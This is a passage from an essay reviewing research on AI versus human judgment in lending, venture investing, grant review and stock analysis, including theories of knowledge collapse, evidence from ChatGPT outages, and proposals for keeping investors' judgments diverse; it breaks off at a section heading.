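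Nearly all of the improvement came from private firms with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For private firms that used social media, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. The suppliers also made larger increases to limits than cuts, which suggests that they mainly knew good things about customers the model had underrated.

Suppliers often adjusted the same customer's limit very differently. The spread of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. Some of this variation must have been noise, but the fall in defaults suggests that some of it reflected knowledge that a shared score would have left out.

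Discretion didn't reduce risk everywhere. Where suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had more late payments. They may have accepted these to win sales, since their sales orders grew much faster. The experiment was also short and covered interest-free credit, so it may be a poor guide to a five-year loan for new presses.

A more recent study is less favourable to loan officers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a small-business lender in China that switched to fully automated decisions in 2021. After regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough and its AI rejected too many applicants, so in 2023 the company hired loan officers again. The AI now weighs more than 20,000 variables and makes a recommendation. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

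For loans approved in 2024, the researchers calculated that the AI's recommendations would have earned more than the officers' decisions did, by an average of about 0.5% of the loan amount. The officers improved on the AI in 52% of cases, but their mistakes lost more money than those improvements gained. They did better when their notes contained soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would support him or why someone was suing him. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, lagged behind colleagues in approvals, or were working in the half hour before dinner.

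This comparison covers only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out any bad borrowers they turned down but the AI would have accepted. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so even if the officers added nothing to average profit, many businesses got money that the AI alone would have denied them.

Algorithms outperformed people more clearly in a randomised experiment in car lending. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *The Impact of Automated Underwriting*, found that algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones.

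A car loan can be complicated even when all the relevant facts are on the form, and people are bad at weighing dozens of recorded facts at once. The suppliers with the slider helped with a different kind of difficulty, where the relevant facts weren't recorded. A bank that sends its officers only the complicated files may therefore be giving them the wrong cases.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

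### Can a language model use the loan officer's notes?

LLMs can use written text that older credit models had to ignore. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT interpret and rewrite loan officers' written assessments, then used both versions to predict defaults. Both contributed to the predictions, and the rewritten notes usually led to more profitable lending. This is what Stein calls hardening soft information, but without the extra paperwork for the loan officer, who still has to visit the firm and notice what is worth writing down.

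LLMs don't necessarily assess ordinary credit data well, though. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, an August 2026 paper, gave a GPT model details of loans from the online lender LendingClub and asked it to predict whether and when each borrower would repay. With a simple prompt, it did worse than conventional machine-learning models on all three measures. Its raw predictions of returns were worse than assuming that every loan would earn the average return.

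Share analysis shows a pattern similar to the lending results. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures and on industry and economic data, and it predicted share returns better than most human analysts. It did best when information was plentiful and public, while people did better when a company was in financial distress or depended heavily on intangible assets such as patents, where knowledge of the particular institution matters more.

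The researchers then added the human analysts' forecasts to the AI's data. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, and it beat the AI alone in most years. It also made fewer extreme errors. So the analysts knew something the AI had missed, even though most of them were worse forecasters than the AI.

Those models predate today's LLMs, which can read far more. But when *Investor's Last Exam* (October 2026) tested AI agents on professional share-investment tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.4 for calculation and only 59.9 for results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.1 and 60.6. Good arithmetic evidently isn't enough to produce good results, although we can't tell from these scores alone whether a human analyst would have done better.

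### Venture funds that learned from past successes

Start-ups have little financial history, so models have to judge them by their resemblance to earlier companies. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli studied what happened when venture funds adopted such models. Dozens had built systems that tracked start-ups and scored their prospects using data on previous ones.

Bonelli found that venture capital funds that adopted AI tools shifted their money towards familiar businesses, meaning start-ups whose descriptions resembled those of earlier venture-backed companies in the same industry. Among these, the funds became better at choosing companies that survived and raised more money. But they also became less likely to back breakthrough companies, which HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* defines as those that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

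Funds that were already cautious might be more likely to buy such tools. Bonelli therefore used the arrival of Amazon's cloud-computing service, which made software companies cheaper to start. Funds in the affected industries had more start-ups to sift through, which gave them a stronger reason to automate. This makes it more plausible that the tools caused the shift, but cheaper computing also changed the kinds of company that people founded, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

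The tools could also broaden venture investing. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* explains that funds can use them to track thousands of start-ups through signals such as hiring and website traffic, instead of relying on referrals and introductions. A founder who knows nobody in the industry might therefore benefit from the same software that puts an unfamiliar business at a disadvantage.

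If only some funds use these tools, others can still back the breakthroughs the tools miss. The danger is greater if nearly all funds use them, because a few successes produce most of the value in venture investing.

### Why the past can mislead about something new

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and technology, have the more fundamental objection that judging the future takes a theory about causes, and that a model trained to predict from existing data can't originate one. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) contrasts their view with the case for AI.

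Felin and Holweg's example is heavier-than-air flight. Around 1900 the record was mostly failures, and a careful forecaster would have bet against the Wright brothers. But the brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, including a way to steer it, and ran experiments to solve each part of the problem. When they started, they had not yet produced the data that would have justified backing them.

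This example is easy to choose in hindsight. Many other inventors had theories that contradicted the record, and most of them were wrong. AI systems also now propose scientific hypotheses, so it isn't clear that only people can form theories. The objection holds up better in a narrower form, that a model scoring start-ups by their resemblance to past successes will underrate one that has a good reason to turn out differently.

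Suppose a retired foreman and an electronics teacher start a company near the bracket maker. It sells a sensor that warns factory owners when an old press is about to fail. A fund's model finds 400 similar start-ups, all with first-time founders selling hardware to small factories. Eight of them, or 2%, succeeded. The fund could buy a fifth of the company for $500,000, and that stake would be worth $6 million if the company succeeded. With a 2% chance of success, the stake is worth $120,000 on average, so the model rejects the investment.

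One investor used to run a stamping plant nearby and knows that three local factories already pay for prototypes. She guesses that half of the start-ups that eventually succeed have paying customers this early, compared with one in twenty of those that fail. Early paying customers are therefore ten times as likely if the company is going to succeed, so the odds of success rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The stake is now worth about $1 million.

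But she may be too optimistic. If one in eight failures also had early customers, the probability of success would be about 7.5% and the stake would be worth about $450,000, slightly less than it costs. The decision depends on how well she judges this kind of evidence, and she may be judging it too favorably because she likes the foreman.

She also knows that the local insurer has just started charging factories more if they don't monitor old presses. The customers of the 400 earlier start-ups had no such reason to buy. This gives her a theory of why those companies failed and why this one might not. The fund could call the insurer to check.

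The 2% is the best estimate the model can make from the data it has. An LLM given information about the prototypes and the insurer might well change the recommendation. But if the model screens applications before anybody at the fund talks to the founders, nobody has a reason to enter that information.

### People also favour what they know

Human investors are not neutral judges of unfamiliar companies. Diag Davenport, a behavioural economist, trained an algorithm on information available when start-ups joined incubators and similar programmes, including their finances and founders' backgrounds. According to Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, venture capitalists had backed companies that the algorithm could identify as poor bets. Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that these investments cost about $900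 million and that only 5% of the flagged companies had a successful exit, such as a sale or stock-market listing.

This is compatible with Bonelli's findings. An algorithm can be good at spotting likely failures and still miss the rare company that becomes enormous. A fund might therefore benefit from using a model to flag weak applications while leaving partners free to back a few low-scoring ones.

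Soft information also depends on who collects it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reviews research suggesting that loan officers interpret it more accurately when they share a background with the borrower. In one study it cites, minority applicants were less likely to complete an application and get a loan when they dealt with white loan officers, and the gap narrowed when the officers were also from minorities. So the loan officer may judge the bracket maker's owner well and still feel uneasy about an immigrant applicant only because she has met few immigrants.

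Replacing a loan officer with an LLM doesn't guarantee fairness, because LLMs can learn prejudices from what people have written. A bank can at least test a model by changing an applicant's name or race and leaving everything else the same, which is much harder to do with an officer. But if the test misses a prejudice, it affects applicants at every bank that uses the model.

### Current models against human investors

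Csaszar and colleagues tested whether LLMs can judge new ventures. They used 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, so neither people nor models could know the results. GPT-5 condensed each project's page to about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and how much it had raised so far.

Each LLM compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons between them. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, using paper copies and no AI.

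| Judge | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone. But with only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and that investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The models did slightly worse on a second set of 26 projects, which no people judged.

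The managers were surprisingly good at picking the biggest winners. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. One project accounted for about two fifths of the top five's total, so this result depends on spotting very few winners. Still, it shows that a crowd that ranks ordinary projects poorly can be good at picking the ones that matter most to a venture fund.

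Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, tested nine LLMs on the records of company founders, and most beat the human benchmarks. In the market as a whole, 1.9% of founders achieved major success, while leading venture firms' picks did so 2.9 times as often. But no investors judged the same founders as the models. About 9% of the founders in the test set were successful, so the researchers had to scale up the human figures to make the comparison.

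These results suggest that the human advantage has shrunk a lot. A good LLM is now probably better than most investors when both have only written information, and models have improved since these tests. But the Kickstarter study gave people no chance to meet a founder, try a product or call a customer. It also tested predictions of how much the public would pledge within weeks, which is easier to predict from a description than whether a company will be worth anything in ten years.

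Venture capitalists still make the final decision themselves, according to interviews by Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026). They use AI to find companies and speed up their research, but according to the study, AI struggles to replicate gut feeling and the conviction investors build through discussion with others. Investors have an interest in believing this. A useful test would let them gather their own information and then check whether their departures from a model's ranking made money, as the slider experiment did for suppliers.

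### Choosing which research to fund

Research grants raise the same problem in a purer form, because they often pay for untried work, and no market price ever shows whether the funder chose well. Funders also struggle to find reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that people turn down nine out of ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder.

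The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses LLMs to sort proposals. Those with the lowest scores go to two human experts for a quick look, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. The rest get three detailed expert reviews. If the LLM scores an unusual idea too low, that score alone can't get it rejected, although two rushed experts who have seen the score might be inclined to agree with it.

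It is hard to tell how good the models are at this. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compared LLMs' scores with reviewers' scores in four funding calls. The LLMs' scores correlated fairly weakly with the reviewers' average, but more strongly than individual reviewers' scores correlated with each other. This comparison favors the LLMs, because averaging removes some of the reviewers' random errors and so makes the average easier to match. When the paper compared the best LLM with individual reviewers instead, the reviewers agreed more with each other than with the LLM.

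Agreement with reviewers may not be the right goal. Nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking the best research, and a model that imitated them perfectly would repeat their biases. In a 1997 study of Swedish medical research grants, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women had to be about two and a half times as productive as men to receive the same competence score.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* also warns that AI companies' political priorities could influence which research gets funded, especially on sensitive topics such as gender identity. Human reviewers have political views too, but a funder can choose reviewers who disagree with one another. If the funder relies on one model, a change the supplier makes for unrelated reasons could alter the chances of every proposal on a topic at once, and rejected applicants would not know why.

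## Do people stop gathering knowledge when they rely on AI?

LLMs are already good at pooling what people have written. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, studied frozen LLMs, whose training text ends at a fixed date. The information the models extracted from that text was related to companies' later results and share returns, even after accounting for standard valuation measures. But somebody has to discover each new fact and write it down before a model can use it.

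Even if a model pooled today's knowledge perfectly, relying on it could leave later models with less knowledge to pool. People learn about companies partly because they have decisions to make, and they may stop learning if a model makes those decisions well.

### How private learning becomes shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed theory of how relying on AI could lead people to stop gathering knowledge. It distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. An investor needs to know how bonds work and how soon she will need her money. She often learns both at once, for instance by reading about bonds while she plans her retirement.

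The loan officer visits the bracket maker to judge whether its owner will repay, and learns that press operators are scarce and that carmakers have begun paying their suppliers late. She tells other people, who use this to judge other firms, but nobody pays her for it. So she, too, makes only as many visits as her own loans justify.

The model works as follows:

1. People choose how much effort to put into learning, and consider only their own decisions.
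2. Their effort also produces a little general knowledge, which the community pools for the next period.
3. The world changes, so some of the old general knowledge goes out of date.
4. AI advises each person on her own situation. She can now decide well with less effort, so she learns less, and the next period inherits less general knowledge.

Let V be the variance of the community's error about general conditions, R the amount that a period's research adds to its precision (1/V), and d the variance that change adds. Then

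next period's V = 1/(1/V + R) + d

Suppose lenders' shared forecast of demand for car parts is typically off by 5 percentage points, a variance of 25. A year of visits cuts the variance to 20, and changes in the industry then raise it back to 25, so knowledge holds steady. If people do half as much research from then on, the variance gradually rises to about 34 and the typical error to 5.8 points.

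That is a fairly mild loss when people do half as much research. The greater danger is that the loss reinforces itself. In the model, knowing your own situation helps only if you also understand general conditions. As general knowledge declines, learning about your own case becomes less useful, so people cut their effort again.

### When the decline doesn't stop

Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls by 1%. Once general knowledge is scarce, halving it lowers the reward by about 29%. It also cuts the effort needed to maintain the rest to a quarter, because imprecise knowledge loses little when the world changes. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, and what remains is more than enough to maintain their knowledge. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an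 eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. The threshold is 4, where people's effort also falls to a quarter, matching the fall in the effort needed.

Above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts with too little eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with. Beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the community had at the start. Below 4, starting with little general knowledge does not lead to this collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, more accurate advice can make people better off up to a point and worse off after that. Better pooling of what people learn always helps.

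Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from this that a regulator might deliberately make personal AI advice less accurate so that people keep learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls this politically infeasible.

### How well the theory fits investing

The critique also points out that nobody has measured the elasticity, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means people would cut their effort by about a third when the reward fell by a tenth. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's cohorts are identical and its generations don't overlap. In a real bank, some older officers already know the district, and some people would keep learning because they enjoy it.

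Another crucial assumption is that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it can add some when a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs. When they include AI-generated knowledge in the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They also let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, and find that their conclusion holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly as the advice gets better.

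The assumption that learning is less profitable when other people learn less is doubtful for listed shares. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that research on the chipmaker is more profitable when fewer people do it. But a bank that finds a sound borrower its rivals have overlooked earns only the interest on one loan, which may not cover the cost of looking. So the theory seems more worrying for the bracket maker than for the chipmaker.

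The loss could also go unnoticed for years. Suppose a bank's officers write notes on 1,000 visits each year, and each note is useful to the bank's model for five years, so the model has 5,000 useful notes. The bank is pleased with the model and cuts visits to 200 a year. A year later the model still has 4,200 useful notes, and the bank's loans may look as good as ever, but after five years the model has only 1,000.

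Outside finance, there is some evidence that people are contributing less to public knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about topics that ChatGPT covers well. These contributors were unpaid, as in the theory, but loan officers and analysts earn salaries, so an employer who values their visits can pay for them.

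### Models that learn from AI-written research

A bank that cuts visits to borrowers could have a model write 800 reports a year from their accounts, replacing the 800 notes the visits would have produced. The bank's files might stay as full as before, and the reports might be clear and accurate, but they would contain no new observations. A later model trained on the files could treat 800 restatements of the accounts as 800 separate pieces of evidence.

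Acemoglu and colleagues cite Ilia Shumailov and others, who found that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. Unusual cases tend to disappear first, which would be bad for an unusual business, such as a metal-stamper that wants to make battery housings. The harm is much smaller when the training data also includes plenty of human writing.

AI now writes some investment research. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* used a detector to estimate how likely each item on two investment websites was to be AI-written. On Seeking Alpha, the average probability rose from almost zero in November 2022 to a peak of 13.7% in late 2023, then fell after the site discouraged such articles. On WallStreetBets, it reached 7.1% by the end of 2024. Some companies now mass-produce research. One, AIBNKO, says it can cover an unlimited number of shares with no human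 involvement, according to eFinancialCareers.

LLM traders can also learn from the news how the market has already reacted. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined the web news that LLM traders read and found that 72% of items about earnings appeared after the company's own filing, and that articles by outside contributors often reported how the share price had already moved. An LLM's judgments of the news had a correlation of 0.119 with the price reaction around the announcement, but only 0.023 with returns from the first trade after the article appeared. So an LLM can seem to understand an event when it has partly read how the price responded. If it then trades on that response, it adds to the price move without adding knowledge.

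Frequent retraining might make such loops worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that when an AI system that pools people's knowledge updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

Researchers have observed only parts of the loop in finance. People publish AI-written research and models read second-hand news, but these studies don't trace any worse investment decision to a model learning from another model's report.

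### What happens when ChatGPT is unavailable

Chatbot outages can show what AI adds to markets, because investors lose access without warning. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong describes a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyse news rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day, and larger among institutions than among small investors.

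Individual trades also moved prices less during the outages, as expected if fewer traders had information. The study also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages.

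Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, much longer than any outage. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts and relied more on industry-wide information. Share prices also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which suggests that they had reflected less of the news beforehand.

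Evidence on small investors is less favourable to AI. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and share prices moved together less. A single common pattern accounted for 14.1% of price movements within an industry, compared with 20.8% in normal periods. Prices were also less volatile, and trading was slightly cheaper. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall further after heavy selling by small investors and then recover, which suggests the sellers were overreacting rather than acting on good information.

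The study also reports that investors disagreed more during ChatGPT outages, but this evidence is weaker because it uses unusually high turnover as a proxy for disagreement. The study had no data on what people asked ChatGPT, so it can't show directly that the answers made them trade alike.

These findings can all be true, because ChatGPT might help institutions find information in company filings while leading many small investors to the same hasty conclusion. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two effects in a model where LLMs bring information into trading but also make traders' errors more alike. In the model, markets become more efficient as adoption begins, then less efficient as it spreads further.

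Investors can turn to another chatbot when ChatGPT fails, so these studies may understate AI's effect. A March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic accounts for this by also tracking Claude and Gemini and separating failures at one company from failures at several. LeCompte writes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that the paper focuses on outages between March 2023 and November 2025 that coincided with news and lasted past the market's close.

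A harder problem is that outages can't show whether people have stopped gathering knowledge. If a driver gets lost when her satnav fails, the satnav was useful, but she may also have forgotten the roads. Similarly, if prices absorb news more slowly without ChatGPT, AI may be adding to what analysts can do, or analysts may have lost the habit of doing the work themselves. Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its launch, when analysts had had little time to lose skills, so the ban is better evidence of a real benefit.

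### What happens to investors' own judgment

Most of the direct evidence of skill loss comes from tasks other than investing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and others in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments and wrote more similar essays. CFA Institute's *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion essay, cites research in which AI users outperformed others but lost their advantage when the tool was taken away. Other studies it cites found that users increasingly accepted AI answers without checking them.

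An experiment with 374 people came closer to a real investment decision. Participants chose between an ordinary index fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash. They could then reconsider with a search engine, a chatbot or no help. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot encouraged people to invest, but that some used it to confirm what they already wanted to believe, even though the chatbot wasn't biased. Someone who does this may feel well informed after learning very little.

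Professional analysts can also get more information than they can use. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied 46,853 company analyses from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI system in December 2023. Reports that cited FactSet then drew on 26% more sources than before, relative to other reports, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate. Accuracy fell mostly among analysts who were already stretched, such as those with complex portfolios or small teams. A machine-learning program given the same information did not become less accurate, so the problem was probably the analysts' limited attention rather than bad information. The researchers could see who cited FactSet but not who used its AI.

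Other analysts have benefited from AI. Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu found in *AI-powered Analysts* that forecasts were more accurate at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully, especially when the analyst had less experience of the company being covered. This helps clients now, but it also gives brokerages less reason to keep analysts on the same company for years, which is how analysts learn what isn't in its filings.

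Experienced people may also leave. Grennan and Michaely (2021) studied an earlier wave of automation and found that analysts who covered companies that generated more data were more likely to quit, especially if they were highly accurate. Competition from AI also made the remaining analysts' research less novel. But some analysts shifted towards work based on soft information, which improved the average forecast.

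The supply of future experts may also shrink. CFA Institute's essay cites evidence that companies adopting AI hire fewer junior employees. Juniors do much of the routine reading that AI can now do, and they pick up tacit skills by working alongside senior colleagues. A brokerage that stops hiring them saves money immediately but may run short of experienced analysts a decade later.

### When analysis is cheap and checking isn't

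Simonian accepts that LLMs remove some of the gaps between investors. Reading a hedge fund's prospectus for unusual fees used to take hours and now takes minutes. But LLMs can't easily replace private information, relationships or tacit judgment. They also have trouble with private loans, because the contracts vary and lenders report results infrequently. Large firms can run their own models on data that nobody else has, so some gaps could widen.

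Making analysis easier also produces more false discoveries. Suppose an investor has an LLM test 10,000 patterns, such as whether cautious wording in annual reports predicts falling share prices. Simonian points out that about 500 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were real. If 100 were real and the tests caught 80 of them, the investor would have about 575 apparent discoveries, of which 86% would be false. An analyst who can run only 20 tests has to choose ideas that make sense. If half of those are real, she might find eight real patterns and perhaps one false one.

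Investors who trade on the same false pattern can push prices in the direction it predicts, which makes it look real for a while. A proper test would expose it but might need three years of results, and the LLM may have changed several times by then. A firm can keep using an old version, but the information in it will go out of date.

Simonian's "algorithmic market hypothesis" is that prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information". It is an untested conjecture about where markets are heading. The argument about false discoveries is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic of testing so many patterns.

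### Whether cheaper analysis leads to more research

The best reply to these worries is that AI makes analysis easier, so more people can study more companies. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* offers some support. Seeking Alpha's authors were 22% more likely to use AI when they wrote about a company for the first time in six months, and they used it more for companies with few analysts or little news. The sentiment of the AI-written articles also predicted share returns over the following week. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the Italian study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that the ban raised trading costs most for companies with little analyst coverage and few institutional investors. AI may therefore be especially useful for studying neglected companies, as long as they publish information it can analyze.

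When AI reads documents for analysts, they can use the time saved to find new facts, which the reading alone doesn't produce. Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, found that analysts at investment banks that had invested in AI took part in more earnings calls and began covering new companies and industries. Their forecasts were better and bolder, especially where private information mattered more and was easier to get. Better management at the banks that invest in AI could explain these differences, but the results were similar when Morgan Stanley introduced its own AI research tool. This is the strongest evidence that analysts won't stop gathering knowledge when they rely on AI.

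Suppose ten analysts each spend 30 hours a week reading, 10 talking to companies and their customers, and 10 writing. AI halves the reading, which frees 150 hours a week across the team. If the analysts spend all of it on conversations, the time spent on those rises from 100 hours to 250. If their employer instead cuts the team to seven and has them cover the same companies, conversation time stays at 100 hours, and it falls only if the employer decides that the conversations are unnecessary too.

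Stock analysts have a strong reason to keep talking to people, because their rivals can read the same filings with the same tools. A bank with a good lending model may have much less reason to keep visiting small manufacturers, since it seldom learns which good borrowers it missed.

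## What could keep judgments diverse, and at what cost?

People who want to keep investors' judgments diverse have suggested varying the models, protecting people's own evidence from the model's influence, or letting the model allocate less of the money. Others accept that investors will think alike and try to limit the damage when they are wrong.

### Using more than one model

Using models from several companies offers good protection when one company's model fails. In his simulation of AI-managed savings, Kohli fed a falsely gloomy signal to one provider's agents for five days. The agents pushed the market down by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by up to 0.19% when it served 10%. But when every provider's agents received the signal, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether clients were concentrated with one provider or spread across ten.

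Mistakes that all the models share are harder to deal with. Ross and colleagues divide the unexplained part of an agent's trading into a part common to one company's models, a part common to all models, and a part specific to that agent. If these parts have variances of 30, 40 and 30, the correlation in unexplained trading is 0.7 between two agents from the same company and 0.4 between two from different companies. A very large group of agents is then worth about 1.4 independent judges if they all come from one company, and about 2.5 if they are spread across many. Adding more companies can't raise that limit, because it averages out only the part common to one company's models.

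Buying models from different companies may add little variety by itself. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider didn't explain how similar two models were, although they had few same-company pairs to compare. But those pairs were different models. Two banks that run exactly the same model on the same accounts share almost everything, so one of them should still add some variety by switching models. Whether the new model comes from a different company may matter less than whether it makes different mistakes. The bank can find that out only by testing both models on old loans.

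The part common to everyone needn't come from training, either. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, it came mainly from giving all the agents the same starting cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar moments. The way agents learn could matter too. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI designs in simulations and found that programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely. A regulator who only counts suppliers would miss that kind of difference.

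Running two models on each application costs little next to a $2 million loan. Paying someone to investigate when the models disagree costs more. If both models wrongly refuse the bracket maker, nobody investigates, because the models agree.

### Varied training and private knowledge

A developer could instead train models to judge differently, for instance by having one version give more weight to order books and another to management quality. Ross and colleagues mention training for varied behaviour as an open question but don't test it. The variety would have to come from different reasonable readings of the evidence, because adding randomness works badly. When Kohli added strong random noise to each agent's opinions, clients' portfolios turned over about 11 times a year instead of once. Clients lost the equivalent of 2.26% a year, and the worst market falls got 12% bigger.

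Models that draw on an organisation's own knowledge look more promising. In Kohli's theory, the number of independent opinions in a very large group is

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' opinions that comes from each client's own circumstances, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. With an H of 0.66, based on recent chatbot use, the result is about 2.0. If clients spread over so many providers that H fell to zero, the result would rise only to 3.5. Raising h to 0.8, with ρ and H unchanged, would raise it to about 6.1.

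So on these assumptions, adding private knowledge does more to keep judgments diverse than adding providers. But the formula applies only if the private part is independent. A bank that trains a model on its officers' notes from visits to borrowers gives the model information that rivals don't have, whereas training it on the credit reports that every other bank buys hardly changes h.

The bank's officers have to spend time making the visits. Small banks are at a disadvantage because a few hundred notes may be too few to train a model well. They could pool their notes, which would improve each bank's model but also make the models more alike.

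### Forming an opinion before seeing the model's

A loan officer who sees a score of 38 out of 100 before she visits the bracket maker will probably look for reasons to agree with it. A bank can ask her to record her own estimate before it shows her the score. Even if she then changes her mind, the bank can later compare her original estimate with what happened.

The best financial evidence for having people record their own judgment before seeing an AI's is the Estimize experiment, in which forecasters produced a better average when they couldn't see one another's forecasts, though it hid other people's forecasts rather than a model's. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order directly. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong.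 Recording an answer first therefore protects independence, but it also leads people to ignore some good advice.

People may also dislike the extra work. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

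A bank can avoid part of this problem by combining the two estimates itself instead of asking the officer to do it. She then doesn't have to decide how far to trust the model, and the bank can adjust the weights as it learns which estimate is more accurate for which borrowers. This only works if she visits the applicant before the model screens them out.

### Separate research teams

People who write down their opinions separately can still make the same mistake if they have read the same things, as the models did in Ross and colleagues' experiment with misleading commentary. An investment firm assessing a chipmaker could give two teams different sources, have one talk to the chipmaker's customers and the other to its suppliers, and keep the teams apart until both have reported.

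Splitting a budget between two teams is better than funding one larger team only if the two teams' errors are different enough. Suppose each team's estimate has a variance of 100. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two estimates has a variance of 50 × (1 + r). If one team with the whole budget could reach a variance of 70, two teams would do better only if r were below 0.4. Teams that ask the same LLM to summarise the same filings could easily have a correlation above that.

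### Paying people to disagree

Prediction markets discourage copying by paying people who disagree and turn out to be right. In a 2015 study of markets inside Google, Ford and a third firm, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that the markets improved on experts' forecasts, lowering average squared error by up to 25%. AI traders could also take part, although in Galanis's experiments they often failed to combine their information when this required several steps of reasoning.

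These markets work best for questions that many people know something about and that will be answered soon, such as how many battery housings carmakers will order next year. They work much less well for a single loan to the bracket maker, because perhaps five people know enough to bet on it, some of them work there, and the answer may take five years. If the bank refuses the loan, there is no answer. Somebody also has to fund the market, because informed traders need others to win money from. Once the price is public, everyone can copy it.

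### Keeping some money out of the model's hands

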